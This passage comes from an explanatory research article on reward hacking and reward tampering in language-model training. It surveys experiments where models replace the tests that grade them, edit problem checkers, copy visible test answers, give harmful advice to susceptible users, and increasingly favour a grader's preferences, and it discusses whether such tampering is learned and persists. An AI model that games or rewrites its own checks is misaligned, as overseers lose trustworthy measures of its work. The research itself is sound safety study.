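| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Scoring every cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model would have failed without cheating, and scoring it as a success assumes that it would have succeeded. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust, and it relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

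METR also cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The problem extends beyond evaluations. The 2026 paper *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* notes that developers have documented reward hacking in recent leading models, and that some cases have caused real-world incidents.

### Which assumption did each experiment violate?

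Language models don't keep a table of values, so the convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't cover them. We can still ask whether their training feedback met the theorem's conditions.

| Experiment | What the model could affect | Was the behaviour prompted or seeded? | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny | Only its own answer | Prompted by hints | The grader's rule matches the intended target |
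| Wu and Tang | The tests for its own answer | Neither | The recorded reward is the true reward |
| Khalifa and colleagues | The problem and its checker | Neither in two models, seeded in others | The recorded reward is the true reward |
| Africa and Ting | The reward itself | The model had to grade itself | The recorded reward is the true reward |
| Hahm and colleagues | The comparisons used to fit the reward model | Seeded | The learned reward does not depend on the model's policy |
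| Williams and colleagues, advice on harmful actions | The user's later experience | Neither, but the users were susceptible by design | The rater's response does not depend on earlier advice |

The middle rows show why stable training is poor evidence against tampering. A rewritten test affects only the answer that contains it, and the same answer would earn the same reward at any point in training. The mean reward therefore depends only on the state and the action, as Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires, but the recorded reward doesn't match the true reward.

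The guarantees for corrupted reward don't apply here either, because they require corruption to be rare, and one of Wu and Tang's models replaced the tests in 99.9 per cent of its answers.

In the advice setting, the user's experience corresponds to the rater's frame of mind in the Q-learning case. Including it in the state would restore the theorem's condition, but the learning target would still not be the intended one. None of these experiments tests what happens when a model permanently changes the people who rate it.

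### Does an incentive to tamper produce tampering?

Even if every theorem about incentives is correct, training may not produce tampering. Reinforcement learning makes the answers a model gives during training more or less likely. If the model never tampers during training, no reward for tampering, however large, can reinforce the behaviour. Africa and Ting's proof, for instance, identifies the best policy but doesn't show that training will reach it.

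EleutherAI, a research group, concludes from this that a training run is very unlikely to produce a model that hacks if the chance of a hack per answer is many orders of magnitude smaller than one divided by the number of answers in the run. Wu and Tang's runs used 200 steps of 256 answers each, or 51,200 in all. If each answer had a constant one-in-a-million chance of tampering successfully, the probability of at least one success would be about 5 per cent. At one chance in 10,000, it would be over 99 per cent.

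Several results support the sceptic. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, across many variations of training, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Six of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models ignored a loophole that would have earned them reward. Even in Wu and Tang's work, training reinforced something the models already did. The first replacements for the grader contained real checks, so the models may have overwritten it by accident, out of a habit of writing tests alongside code.

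But the same results show that getting past this barrier takes little. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 200 examples were enough. They came from another model's occasional cheating rather than being planted, and they got through a common kind of filter that kept whatever passed the tests. Wu and Tang's models needed only access to the tests. Williams and colleagues started from a safety-trained model and relied on random variation in its answers, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

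A low rate of hacking at the start of training may not last, because reinforcing one shortcut may make others more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports 2026 evidence of a more general shift in o3, an older OpenAI model. It compares how far the model follows preferences about coding style when they belong to a grader and when they belong to someone else, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. Over four checkpoints of reinforcement learning, the model increasingly favoured the grader's preferences, while comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less. Favouring a grader isn't tampering with it, but a model that has learned to look for what the grader will reward might try a kind of tampering that training never rewarded. The sceptic's calculation leaves out this possibility.

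The sceptical argument is therefore right that an incentive to tamper is not enough for a system to learn to do it, but this is reassuring only when developers can show that tampering is too rare to be reinforced. EleutherAI notes that the frequency of tampering is hard to estimate because so many different answers can count as hacks.

### Does tampering outlast the opportunity?

Tampering can fade when it isn't rewarded. Wu and Tang's models largely stopped replacing the tests within about ten steps when their first attempts failed, but resumed once they found a version that worked.

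Some effects of learning to tamper remain after a model loses access to the grader. Without access, the Phi-4-mini model that had learned to tamper solved 1.2 per cent of the programming problems, compared with 15.2 per cent for the copy that had never had access. On a separate set of programming problems, they solved 57.3 and 68.2 per cent. The lower scores may reflect skills the model never learned as well as skills it lost.

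Khalifa and colleagues report that cheating also spread to standard programming problems, where the model had no checker to edit and they looked for answers copied from the visible tests. A model that had learned to alter a grader could therefore go on to exploit one it cannot change.

Teaching a model beforehand that cheating is harmless doesn't reliably limit these effects. Jose and Stastny trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to exploit the tests, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

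To test directly whether tampering persists, a developer could repair the grader and continue training. The sceptic's argument would then count against the developer, because training can reinforce honest solutions only if the model still produces some. If all problems were equally hard, a model that solves 15.2 per cent of them would produce at least one correct answer in about 93 per cent of groups of 16 answers. For a model that solves 1.2 per cent, that figure would be only about 18 per cent, so the model might be slow to recover even after tampering was no longer rewarded.
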